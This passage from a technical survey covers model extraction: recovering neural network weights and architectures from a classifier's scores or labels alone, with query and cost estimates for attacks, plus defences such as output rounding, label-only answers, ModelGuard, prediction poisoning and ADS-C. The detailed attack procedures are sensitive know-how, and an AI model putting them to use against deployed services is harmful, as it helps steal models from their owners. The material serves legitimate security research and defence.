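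Most of the attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. For a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the architecture is the number and size of the layers, which researchers already had ways of finding. An attacker has more to find in a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called the kernel, at many positions in the image. A pooling step often follows, which replaces each small block of results with its average or largest value.

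Liu, Ma and colleagues found in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) that a layer's recovered weights reveal its structure. Suppose an attacker recovers a neuron's weights for a 28 × 28 image and arranges them in the shape of the image. If all of them are non-zero, the layer is fully connected. If only a 3 × 3 patch is non-zero, the layer is convolutional and its kernel is 3 × 3. If the patches of neighboring neurons start at columns 0, 2 and 4, the kernel moves two pixels at a time. The values inside the patches show how many different kernels the layer has and how it handles the edges of the image.

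Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, creates another kind of bend at inputs where a different value in the block becomes the largest. The weights recovered there are the difference between copies of the kernel at two positions, which shows that both positions belong to the same block. From many such pairs, the attacker works out the size and spacing of the blocks.

The method identified the architecture of every network tested, with only a few additional queries. It reuses the measurements attackers already make when recovering the weights, so it can be combined with any existing attack on convolutional networks. Keeping the architecture secret therefore does little to protect a network whose weights could otherwise be recovered directly.

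### Networks that are hard to copy in theory

These successes seem to conflict with proofs that copying a network can be practically impossible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that when each input feature can take $p$ possible values, some networks with $3k$ hidden neurons require on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy. The 30-neuron network described at the beginning, which almost always returns zero, is the case $k = 10$ and $p = 256$.

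Their proof that checking functional equivalence is NP-hard uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. They construct two networks whose outputs differ only on inputs that encode a solution. Anyone who could always tell whether the networks were equivalent could therefore solve the subset-sum problem.

Both theorems prove that hard networks exist, but they don't show that training produces them. For most neurons in trained networks, an attacker can find an input where the neuron switches by searching along random lines. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found that some neurons in their trained networks were always off, but an attacker can ignore these because they never affect the output. A neuron that almost never switches behaves almost linearly, so the attacker can absorb it into the next layer with little error.

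An older theorem by Blum and Rivest shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a three-neuron network fits a given list of inputs and outputs. But the theorem assumes that the list is fixed in advance, whereas an extraction attacker chooses the inputs. An attack on a trained network may still fail. Liu and colleagues could not recover some weights with any number of queries, which shows that existing methods can miss parts of a trained network.

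### How far commercial services are from these conditions

The attacks assume that the service calculates and returns its scores in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In the two-feature example, a step of 0.001 past the critical point changes the output from 1 to 1.002. A service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times, which hides the bend. A larger step would make the change visible, but in a real network it would cross the critical points of other neurons. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding can make a change of 0.002 too inaccurate to use. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies attacks through a device's power use, concludes that the query-based attacks do not apply to its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic. Liu and colleagues name rounding errors as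 the main limit on their complete attack, even with 64-bit arithmetic.

Returning probabilities instead of logits does not help if the probabilities are very precise, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities bends at the same critical points. Returning only the class name removes the scores, but in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) use different methods to recover weights from labels alone. They write that services usually do not show logits to users. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails if the service alters its probabilities or returns only labels, although they did not test attackers who adapt to such measures.

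The attacker must also be able to submit any input, including negative numbers and tiny fractions. A service that accepts numerical records may allow this, but one that accepts ordinary image files rounds every pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker cannot raise a pixel by 0.001.

Finally, the networks in these experiments are small and simple. The deep networks that were completely extracted had at most about 25,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million classified only 52% of test images correctly, far below good image classifiers. The attacks also don't cover networks with some common modern features, such as connections that skip layers. The main success against large models so far has been recovering the last layer of deployed language models.

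A trained copy is therefore the more realistic threat to the owner of a large image classifier. A small network that scores numerical records is much more exposed to weight recovery. For example, a fraud detector with 30 input features and one hidden layer of 20 neurons has 641 parameters. If it accepts arbitrary numbers and returns scores in full precision, an attacker would need roughly 8,000 queries to recover the weights, at the rate Jagielski and colleagues measured. Those queries would have cost about 80 cents at Amazon's old price.

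## Recovering a network's weights from class labels alone

The attacks in the previous section calculate a neuron's weights from small changes in a score. A label stays the same when an attacker moves an input slightly, unless the input crosses a boundary between classes. Withholding scores therefore seemed to prevent direct recovery of the weights. Lowd and Meek's search needs only labels, but it is limited to linear classifiers, which have a single flat boundary.

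The first label-only attack on ReLU networks with hidden layers appeared at the cryptography conference Asiacrypt in 2024. It took exponential time and worked only on a limited range of models, according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025). At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a method that they said ran in polynomial time. It uses the shape of the decision boundary to obtain the information missing from the labels.

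### Where the boundary bends

The boundary between two classes lies where their logits are equal. The logits are linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the boundary is made of flat pieces. It usually bends where a neuron switches, because the logits change slope there. An attacker can find these bends using only labels.

Suppose a classifier has two features, three classes and two hidden neurons:

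$$h = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 4x_2 - 3), \qquad m = \text{ReLU}(x_2 + 10)$$

The logit is 0 for class A, $m - 10 + 0.25h$ for class B and $2m - 21 + 0.5h$ for class C. Where $h$ is zero and $m$ is active, the logits of B and C are $x_2$ and $2x_2 - 1$, so the boundary between A and B runs along $x_2 = 0$ and the boundary between B and C along $x_2 = 1$. Where $h$ is active, its contribution cancels the $x_2$ terms, so both boundaries turn. The boundary between A and B turns at (1.5, 0) and continues down along $x_1 = 1.5$. The boundary between B and C turns at (3.5, 1) and continues down along $x_1 = 3.5$.

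Both corners lie on the line where $h$ switches. The line through them is $x_1 - 2x_2 - 1.5 = 0$, which gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. The attacker then follows the two boundaries further down and finds two more corners, at (1.5, −10) and (3.5, −10). The line through these is $x_2 = -10$, where $m$ switches.

The attacker must also work out which corners belong to the same neuron. With two features, the corners alone can't show this, because a line passes through any two points. With three features, each neuron switches between active and inactive at a plane, and the boundary bends along a crease where the boundary meets that plane. The attacker can group creases by testing whether they lie in one plane, since two creases made by the same neuron do and creases made by different neurons usually do not. With $d$ features, each crease has $d - 2$ dimensions, and the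 same test works. Ito and colleagues call the crease an intersection space and any point on it an intersection point.

To find a crease, the attacker first locates a point on the boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels. The attacker takes a small sideways step and searches again to find a second boundary point nearby, then follows the straight line through these two points. When the line leaves the boundary, it has passed a crease. Finally, the attacker measures the slope of the boundary on both sides of the crease, which takes a separate search for each feature.

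Two creases are enough to recover a neuron in the first layer. For a deeper neuron, the surface where it switches is bent in the input space but flat in the space of the previous layer's outputs. The attacker therefore works layer by layer, as in recovery from scores, and expresses each crease in terms of those outputs. The attacker may also need extra creases to find weights that are hidden when neurons in the previous layer are inactive.

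### Deciding the sign

An attacker can infer from the slope of the boundary on which side of the corner at (1.5, 0) $h$ is active. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the logits, so where $h$ is inactive, the slope must come entirely from the weights of other neurons. The only other neuron has weights (0, 1), so it can account for the boundary to the left of the corner, which depends only on $x_2$, but not the boundary below it, which depends only on $x_1$. So $h$ is inactive on the left, and its weights are a positive multiple of (1, −2).

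This test determines every sign in the first layer of a network with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, because the other 127 neurons cannot account for every direction in a 784-dimensional space. In deeper layers, the other neurons often do account for every direction, so the attacker has to rely on statistics.

In the Eurocrypt method, the attacker starts at a crease and walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the crease's neuron is active and passes its changes on. The attacker decides which side is active by majority vote over 100 to 1,000 intersection points per neuron. Each walk needs many precise measurements, and small errors can look like bends. For trained networks, Carlini and colleagues tested the procedure only with direct access to the network's internal values.

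In September 2026, Ito and colleagues replaced the walks with a calculation on slopes the attacker has already measured, so it needs no additional queries. On the side where the neuron is active, its weights are part of the boundary's slope, so the slope tends to align more closely with them, in the same or the opposite direction. The method compares how strong this alignment is on each side, after correcting for directions that many neurons share. With 50 intersection points per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of a digit-classifying network, while walking from the same points found 337. Both tests used the exact weights of the earlier layers, which a real attacker would know only approximately.

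### What labels cannot reveal

Even a perfect label-only attack leaves the logits partly undetermined. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number $\lambda$, or adding the same amount $c(x)$ to all of them, never changes which is largest:

$$z_k(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \lambda z_k(x) + c(x)$$

Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the label unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 also leaves the label unchanged, but it raises the winning class's probability from 0.67 to 0.87.

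Even class probabilities don't reveal a constant added to every logit, so an attacker who sees only labels is missing just one more number, the scale $\lambda$. If the copy is otherwise exact, a single answer with a precise score would be enough to calculate $\lambda$. Without such an answer, the copy gives the right classes with the wrong confidence.

### The dispute over polynomial time

The Eurocrypt attack needs intersection points for every neuron, and Carlini and colleagues assumed that a polynomial number of queries would find them. In October 2025, Ito and colleagues argued that this assumption becomes unrealistic in deep networks, because some neurons are almost always active or almost always inactive.

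If a neuron is active on a share $p$ of random inputs, the probability that it is active on exactly one of two such inputs is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time and 0.0002 for one that is active 99.99% of the time. Ito and colleagues collected a million intersection points from trained networks and found that the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to this probability. The second neuron would therefore have about 2,500 times fewer points than the first.

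They then measured how this changes with depth in 20-layer networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. For the most one-sided neurons, the probability of the rarer state fell exponentially with each layer. If it halved every layer, for example, an attacker would need about a million times as many queries after 20 layers.

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, but not one that is always active, because its output affects every later layer. If the attacker leaves it out, the weights calculated for the next layer are wrong, and collecting more intersection points reduces the error only up to a limit. The remaining error is smaller in wider networks.

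To solve this problem, Ito and colleagues proposed cross-layer extraction, which relies on the fact that an always-active neuron is simply a linear function. Suppose that such a neuron computes $2y_1 - y_2 + 1$ from the outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ of the previous layer, and that a neuron in the next layer receives

$$3u + 5(2y_1 - y_2 + 1) - 4 = 3u + 10y_1 - 5y_2 + 1$$

where $u$ is the output of an ordinary neuron. The attacker treats the later neuron as if it were connected directly to $y_1$ and $y_2$, and uses its intersection points to find the ratios of 3, 10 and −5. The last two reveal the hidden neuron's weights up to scale. If a layer has several always-active neurons, the attacker recovers only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce their effect.

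The copy is exact as long as those neurons stay in their usual state. In a test on a network 256 neurons wide, with 13 always-active neurons in one layer, the method recovered the combined effect of those 13 almost perfectly. But the paper describes both its own attack and the Eurocrypt attack as entirely theoretical, because both assume the attacker can measure intersection points without error.

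The exponential growth was measured on one kind of network with random inputs, so other trained networks may behave differently. Still, it shows that the assumption behind the polynomial-time claim can fail in accurate networks. The problem is worse for very deep networks than for shallow ones. When Ito and colleagues later attacked networks with four and six hidden layers, they found no neurons that were always active.

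### Complete extractions from labels

These attacks, published in September 2026, were the first to extract trained deep networks using only labels. Carlini and colleagues had already added a complete label-only extraction to their paper, but it targeted an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They chose mutually perpendicular weights and adjusted the biases so that each neuron was active about half the time. Ito and colleagues point out that these choices make the signs much easier to find.

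A trained network also produces misleading creases. When several lie in the same flat piece of the boundary, the attacker may mistake the boundary's slope for a neuron's weights. To prevent this, Ito and colleagues discard a candidate neuron if its weights match the boundary slopes measured at nearly all its intersection points. They also predict where else a real neuron would bend the boundary and check for a bend there. When they cannot determine a weight from the creases they have, they search for more informative ones or use cross-layer extraction, which can recover some of the weights that Liu and colleagues could not obtain from scores with any number of queries.

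All four targets had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 16 neurons and 10 output units, which the table includes in the neuron counts.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Neurons recovered | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 74 of 74 | 98.48% |
| Digits | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 103 of 106 | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 74 of 74 | 100.00% |
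| Clothing | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 105 of 106 | 99.74% |

The attackers measured agreement on 100,000 inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. These inputs look like static, and about half of their values are negative, which cannot happen in an ordinary picture. The percentages therefore do not measure how often the copies would agree with the targets on real pictures of digits or clothes. The four missing neurons were active on at most 1% of the random inputs, but they could be active more often on real pictures.

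The recovered weights are stronger evidence, because their largest error was less than 0.00001 when every hidden neuron's weights were scaled to length 1. The least faithful copy had no missing neurons, so its disagreements with the original network probably came from small numerical errors.

The attackers used almost all their queries to find creases, each of which took about 265,000 queries to find. They collected 20,000 creases for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each with six. For a smaller network, the queries would have cost about $530,000 at Amazon's old price and taken two months at 1,000 queries per second. For a larger one, they would have cost about $10.6 million and taken more than three years. The later calculations took between about two minutes and a few hours.

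### Faster grouping and larger networks

Sorting the creases by neuron can also be a bottleneck. The Eurocrypt method compares creases in pairs, and each comparison is slow. In August 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues presented a much faster test in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. For each crease, they take the slope of the boundary on one side and subtract the part that points along the slope on the other side. In a wide layer, the remainder points almost exactly along the neuron's weights, so creases of the same neuron give nearly parallel results. Sorting 2,000 intersection points took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method.

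The approximation is worse in narrow layers, where Chen and colleagues use a slower but more reliable variant. On a digit network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, they recovered the weight directions for the first two layers and for 26 neurons in the third. At each stage they supplied the true weights of the earlier layers, because the Eurocrypt method had left some signs wrong in deep layers. The results show that grouping is no longer the main obstacle, but they did not extract the complete network.

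The same paper reports the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling. The attacker can combine creases from different neurons to find the kernel they share. Chen and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from 1998, with about 2.1 billion queries in under 13 hours. They attacked the second layer using the weights they had recovered for the first, which makes this result closer to a real attack. The attack did not include the fully connected layers that follow.

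For larger networks, researchers have relied on information that a label-only attacker wouldn't have. One common test network, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, has 832 hidden neurons and about 935,000 parameters. Carlini and colleagues used the network's internal values to find and group its creases. Chen and colleagues grouped creases without these values and recovered weight directions for 494 of the 512 neurons in the first two layers, but still used the network's gradients to find the creases.

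In *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues attacked two networks of this size by combining weight recovery with ordinary training on labels. Their theory assumes an attacker who sees only labels, but their program also reads the gap between the two highest logits, gradients, the activity of hidden neurons and the true weights. In a smaller network, removing access to the logit gap alone reduced the number of recovered neurons from 142 to 24 out of 256.

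Even with this help, the copies of the CIFAR-10 networks agreed with their targets on only 56.40% and 58.29% of test photographs. Copies trained on labels alone reached 50.33% and 52.86%, but they had no inside information, so the comparison is unequal. The better of the first two copies had weight directions for 807 of its 832 hidden neurons, but only about 54% of the signs were right, little better than guessing. These sign errors may explain much of the disagreement.

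High agreement on an easy task is poor evidence that an attacker has recovered the weights. On a simple artificial task, a copy with directions for only 139 of 256 neurons agreed with its target on every test input. In a separate run on the same target, agreement rose from 14.34% to 100% when Biswas and colleagues trained the output layer on the target's labels.

### The distance from deployed classifiers

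The largest network fully extracted from labels alone has about 14,000 parameters. The classifier trained on Instagram pictures has 193 million and a more complicated design. The six-layer networks have only 4% more parameters than the four-layer ones, but extracting them required twenty times as many creases. Two depths are too few to show how fast this number grows with depth, and there is no evidence that the method is practical for large image classifiers.

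The fraud detector described earlier, with 30 features and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, is much more exposed. Chen and colleagues needed about 21 million queries to recover the first layer of their digit network, or roughly 5,000 per parameter. At that rate, recovering the detector's hidden layer would take about 3 million queries and cost about $310 at Amazon's old price. The attacker could then train the output layer on the labels already collected. If the detector returned precise scores, copying the whole network would cost 80 cents.

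Like the estimate for recovery from scores, this one assumes that the detector accepts arbitrary numbers and calculates in high precision. Rounding the inputs would make the boundary much harder to locate. Rounding the scores would not protect the detector, because the attack doesn't use them.

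## Returning less information, or altered information

Every attack described so far depends on what the classifier returns, so an owner can make copying harder by withholding part of each answer or by altering the scores to mislead anyone who trains a copy on them.

### Rounding the scores

Rounding gives a linear model little protection. In the earlier example, an attacker needed three queries to copy a logistic regression with weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5. If the service rounds its probabilities to one decimal place, the same queries give slightly different equations.

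| Input | Probability returned | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.41 | $\beta = 0.41$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1.39 | $w_1 + \beta = 1.39$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | −1.39 | $w_2 + \beta = -1.39$ |

The recovered bias is about 0.41 and the weights are about 0.98 and −1.79. This copy gives the same class as the original on about 98.8% of inputs drawn uniformly with both features between 0 and 1.

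With more queries, the attacker can remove the remaining error. The rounded probability changes from 0.6 to 0.7 exactly where the true probability is 0.65. If the attacker keeps the second feature at 0 and raises the first, this jump occurs at 0.119, and the next one, where the true probability is 0.75, occurs at 0.599. The log-odds at these two points are 0.619 and 1.099. Both the inputs and the log-odds differ by 0.480, so the first feature's weight is 1, and the bias is 0.619 − 0.119 = 0.5. Finding a jump to within a thousandth takes about ten queries, and three jumps are enough for this model. Rounding therefore increases the number of queries needed from three to about 30, provided that the attacker can adjust the features gradually.

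Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding against their own attacks. BigML already rounded its scores to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the equation-solving attack against softmax models. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies trained on labels alone. Rounding protected classification trees better, because it gives different leaves the same confidence value, but it did not protect trees that predict a number. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the path-finding attack on most of the classification trees, but on two of them the attack worked equally well until scores were rounded to two decimals.

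Recovering a neural network's weights requires much more precise scores. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break their attack. In a 2026 student report, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against it. When they rounded the outputs to multiples of about 0.0000000005, too fine for any customer to notice, the attack failed in all nine runs. They then wrote a new attack that measures each slope over the widest interval without a critical point, so the output changes by many rounding steps. It succeeded in five of six runs with a rounding step of about 0.000008, but in only one of six with a step of about 0.00003.

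The evidence is mixed on whether rounding to four decimals protects a network. The six targets that suggest it does had only 10 or 20 hidden neurons, and in a preliminary test on a slightly deeper network, the new attack still produced a useful copy with a step of about 0.008. A copy counted as useful if its average error was below 50%, a lenient standard. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tested four-decimal rounding on a different kind of network, one without sharp bends. The score for how well the recovered weight directions matched the true ones fell to 0.33, but rose to 0.92 when the attacker used steps 30 times as large. Adding random noise of similar size gave almost the same results.

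Rounding the weights instead of the outputs is even less effective. Noman and colleagues found that the original attack still worked almost perfectly when the weights were rounded to 16 bits, because the slope of the rounded network's output still changes abruptly wherever a neuron switches on or off.

### Returning fewer scores, or none

Some services return scores for only the highest-ranked classes. This does not stop equation solving, because the ratio of any two probabilities still gives a linear equation. With only the top two scores, each answer gives one equation, so copying the five-class census model would take about 424 queries instead of 106, provided that every class appears among the top two often enough. A copy trained on these partial scores may be no worse than one trained on all of them, as in the attack on the Instagram classifier.

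Withholding all the scores has a larger effect. It stops equation solving, path-finding by confidence values and the recovery of weights from scores. An attacker who wants a neural network's exact weights must then use label-only methods that have so far worked only on small networks. Withholding scores does not stop an attacker from training a copy. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much it helps against attackers who send 50,000 photographs from another collection. The table shows the accuracy of the best copy from any attack tested. Caltech256 contains photographs of everyday objects in 256 classes, and CUB200 of 200 bird species.

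| Classifier | Target model | All scores | Scores with one decimal | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 | 82.2% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% |

Withholding the scores reduced the attacker's result by 18 points on bird species but by less than two on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues say the effect on CIFAR-10 was small because it has only ten classes. The scores probably help more for bird species because they show which species look alike.

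The best label-only copies came from an attack that partly rebuilds the missing scores. The attacker sends several slightly shifted or rotated versions of each photograph and averages the answers. If seven of ten versions are labeled "wolf" and three "dog", the attacker can train the copy on scores of 0.7 for wolf and 0.3 for dog. On bird species, this raised the copy's accuracy from 49.1% to 53.3%, but it required several queries per photograph.

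| Measure | Attacks it stops | Attacks it only slows or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Weight recovery that uses very small steps | Equation solving, path-finding, weight recovery with larger steps, training a copy |
| Top classes only | None | Equation solving with several classes |
| Label only | Equation solving, path-finding by confidence values, weight recovery from scores | Training a copy, copying a linear model or a decision tree by other methods |

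Returning some wrong labels may not stop label-only copying either. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested its label-only attack against a service that changes 10% of the labels it returns, and the attack still worked.

### Altering the scores

Most of the more elaborate protections return a full set of scores but alter them. The owner usually limits the total change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the individual probabilities and can be at most 2. For example, changing 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26 alters two of the probabilities by 0.17 each, for a total of 0.34.

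Reverse sigmoid, one of the simplest methods, applies a fixed formula that lowers high scores and raises low ones. Adaptive misinformation answers ordinary inputs normally but returns wrong answers for inputs that look unlike the training data. Some genuine inputs also look unusual, so this lowers accuracy. In an experiment in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the strictest setting reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%.

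Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, aimed the alteration at the attacker's training procedure. When an attacker trains a copy $\hat f$ with parameters $w$ on the scores $y$ for an input $x$, gradient descent adjusts the parameters according to the gradient

$$g(y) = -\sum_k y_k \nabla_w \ln \hat f_k(x)$$

The owner looks for altered scores $\tilde y$ that turn this gradient as far as possible from its original direction:

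$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \text{angle}\big(g(y),\, g(\tilde y)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |\tilde y_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon$$

The owner doesn't know the attacker's copy, so they have to use a network of their own in its place. Orekondy and colleagues report that the method made the attacker's error rate up to 85 times as high. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) later presented a related method that changed the attacker's gradients even more.

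ModelGuard has two versions, and both keep the winning class and limit the total change to the scores. The first, ModelGuard-W, returns the scores that differ most from the true ones by a measure related to cross-entropy. It is designed for an attacker who trains on the answers more or less as received.

The second, ModelGuard-S, is designed for an attacker who tries to work out the original scores, so it gives many different inputs the same answer. For each winning class, the service keeps a list of score sets it has already returned. For a new input, it returns the first set on the list that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true scores. If there is none, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list.

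Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the list for "spam" contains only (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). An email with true scores of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) differs from that entry by 0.26, so the service returns the stored set. An email with scores of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) differs by 0.62, so the service adds its scores to the list as the second entry. An attacker who receives the first set cannot tell which of the many nearby score sets was the true one.

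Tang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the attacker's error. For $N$ answers with $C$ classes, let $Y$ be the true scores, $\hat Y$ the returned ones and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's reconstruction. Then

$$E\big[\|\tilde Y - Y\|^2\big] \ge \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat Y)\right)$$

The entropy $h(Y \mid \hat Y)$ measures how uncertain the true scores remain after the attacker sees the returned ones. The greater this uncertainty, the larger the error of even the best reconstruction.

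The service returns the first suitable set rather than the nearest because the nearest can change as the list grows. When Tang and colleagues tried the nearest-set rule and sent the same 50,000 images twice, between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the classifier. Averaging each changed pair brought an attacker closer to the true scores.

### How attackers undo the alterations

*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that estimates a service's true scores from its altered ones. The attacker trains several small classifiers, records their true scores, and alters these in the way the service does. The attacker then trains a network to recover the original scores from the altered ones, applies it to the service's answers, and trains the copy on the resulting estimates. If the attacker doesn't know which alteration the service uses, they use a second component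 to try to identify it.

Tang and colleagues also built their own attack, which looks up many score sets that would produce the observed answer and averages them. The table gives the accuracy of the Caltech256 copies. All the methods with an adjustable limit allowed a total change of about 1.

| What the service returns | Training on the answers as received | With D-DAE | Strongest attack tested |
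|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scores | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 51.0% | 80.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Label only | 72.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |

Prediction poisoning seemed to lower the attacker's result by almost 17 points, but D-DAE recovered 14 of them. The last column probably overstates what a real attacker could do, because the lookup attack saved computation by searching only near the true scores, which a real attacker would not know. D-DAE did not use the true scores, and it failed against ModelGuard-W.

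ModelGuard-S cannot be stronger than returning only labels against an attacker who picks the best method, although it appears slightly stronger. The service never changes the winning class, so the attacker can ignore the scores, use the labels with the averaging trick described above, and reach the same 75.8%. The best attack on any protection that preserves the winning class will do at least as well as it would on a label-only service. ModelGuard-S protects nearly as well as returning only labels while still giving customers some information about confidence.

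### Protection during training

Other methods change the classifier itself, so the service can return its scores unaltered. These methods require retraining, which Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, consider undesirable or infeasible for many deployed models.

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed such a method against weight recovery, the TraintoDefend defence mentioned earlier. During training, the owner adds a penalty for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons:

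$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \|W_i - W_j\|^2$$

Neurons with similar weights should switch at nearly the same inputs, so an attacker who measures a bend in the output would see the combined effect of several neurons. Existing attacks did not succeed on the protected networks within 48 hours.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* found that the attacks had failed because they sorted the measurements incorrectly, not because the attacker's steps crossed two switching points at once. With small steps, such double crossings almost never happened, and in six protected networks they did not happen at all with steps of up to about 0.00003. The old attack assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios matched, so it would confuse a neuron with weights (2, 4, 6, 1) and another with weights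 (2, 4, 6, 9). A new rule compares all the weights and the bias at once, using a single scale. It raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks. The experiments covered only the first layer, which was the one the defence protected.

Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model reveals about any single training record, does not prevent extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about the data, but an attacker can still recover its weights by solving equations.

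### ADS-C and the break-even test

In July 2026, Ullah and Khojasteh published ADS-C, which adapts antidistillation sampling, a method designed for language models. Their break-even test for such protections divides the percentage points of accuracy that the copy loses by the points that the service loses. At a ratio of 1, the owner might as well deploy a worse model, so a useful protection needs a ratio well above 1.

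The owner first trains a small proxy network to stand in for the attacker's copy. On a set of held-out examples, the owner measures how far the proxy's answers differ from the classifier's and computes the direction $v$ in which a change to the proxy's parameters $\theta$ would increase this difference fastest. The owner then makes two fixed versions of the proxy, one moved slightly in this direction and one moved the opposite way. For each query, the service compares their probabilities for every class $k$:

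$$\Delta_k = \frac{\ln p_k(\theta + \epsilon v) - \ln p_k(\theta - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

If $\Delta_k$ is positive, the worse version of the proxy gives class $k$ a higher probability, so training a copy to do the same should make the copy worse too. The service adds $\lambda\Delta_k$ to each class's logit, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change, and converts the results to probabilities.

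Take the email with logits of 2 for "spam", 1 for "advertising" and 0 for "personal", and suppose that the values of $\Delta$ are 0, 1 and 4. At a strength of 1, the logits become 2, 2 and 4, so the service would wrongly answer "personal". ADS-C prevents this by calculating a separate limit for each input. If $t$ is the winning class, the limit is

$$\lambda(x) = \min_{k:\,\Delta_k > \Delta_t} \frac{z_t - z_k - m}{\Delta_k - \Delta_t}$$

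where $m$ is a small safety margin, set to 0.05. "Advertising" allows a strength of up to 0.95 / 1 = 0.95, and "personal" allows up to 1.95 / 4 = 0.49, so the service uses 0.49. The probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.39, 0.23 and 0.37. The answer is still "spam", but "personal" is now a close second. If the limit is higher than the strength the owner asked for, the service uses the owner's setting, and if the limit is negative, it leaves the scores alone. The winning class never changes, so neither does the service's accuracy.

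Without this limit, the method failed the break-even test. At a strength of 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the copy lost 5.9 points and the service lost 12.2, a ratio of 0.48. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.85.

Ullah and Khojasteh trace this failure to the classifier's overconfidence. For the median CIFAR-10 image, it gave the winning class a probability above 0.99999, and the other nine classes shared less than one millionth. Multiplying such tiny probabilities by ten makes no visible difference to a copy, so at low strengths the method affected neither the copy nor the service. But the classifier was less certain about some inputs. On CIFAR-100, the two highest logits were less than 1 apart for 13.4% of images, and these images were the first to get wrong answers as the strength increased. Each wrong answer counts as a full error for the service, but swapping probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 hardly changes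 what the copy learns.

Raising the temperature to make the scores less extreme did not solve the problem. It strengthened the alteration but also narrowed the gaps between scores, so the service gave more wrong answers. Used alone, a higher temperature could even help the attacker. At a temperature of 4, the CIFAR-100 copy gained 4.7 points because the scores revealed more of the ranking below the winning class.

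The limit on each input changes the result. The table shows the accuracies at the highest strength tested with ADS-C. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, with or without ADS-C | 71.23% | 92.70% | 80.07% |
| Copy trained on unaltered scores | 47.34% | 81.44% | 47.84% |
| Copy trained on ADS-C's scores | 29.95% | 51.80% | 34.51% |
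| Copy trained on labels alone | 47.01% | 81.55% | not reported |

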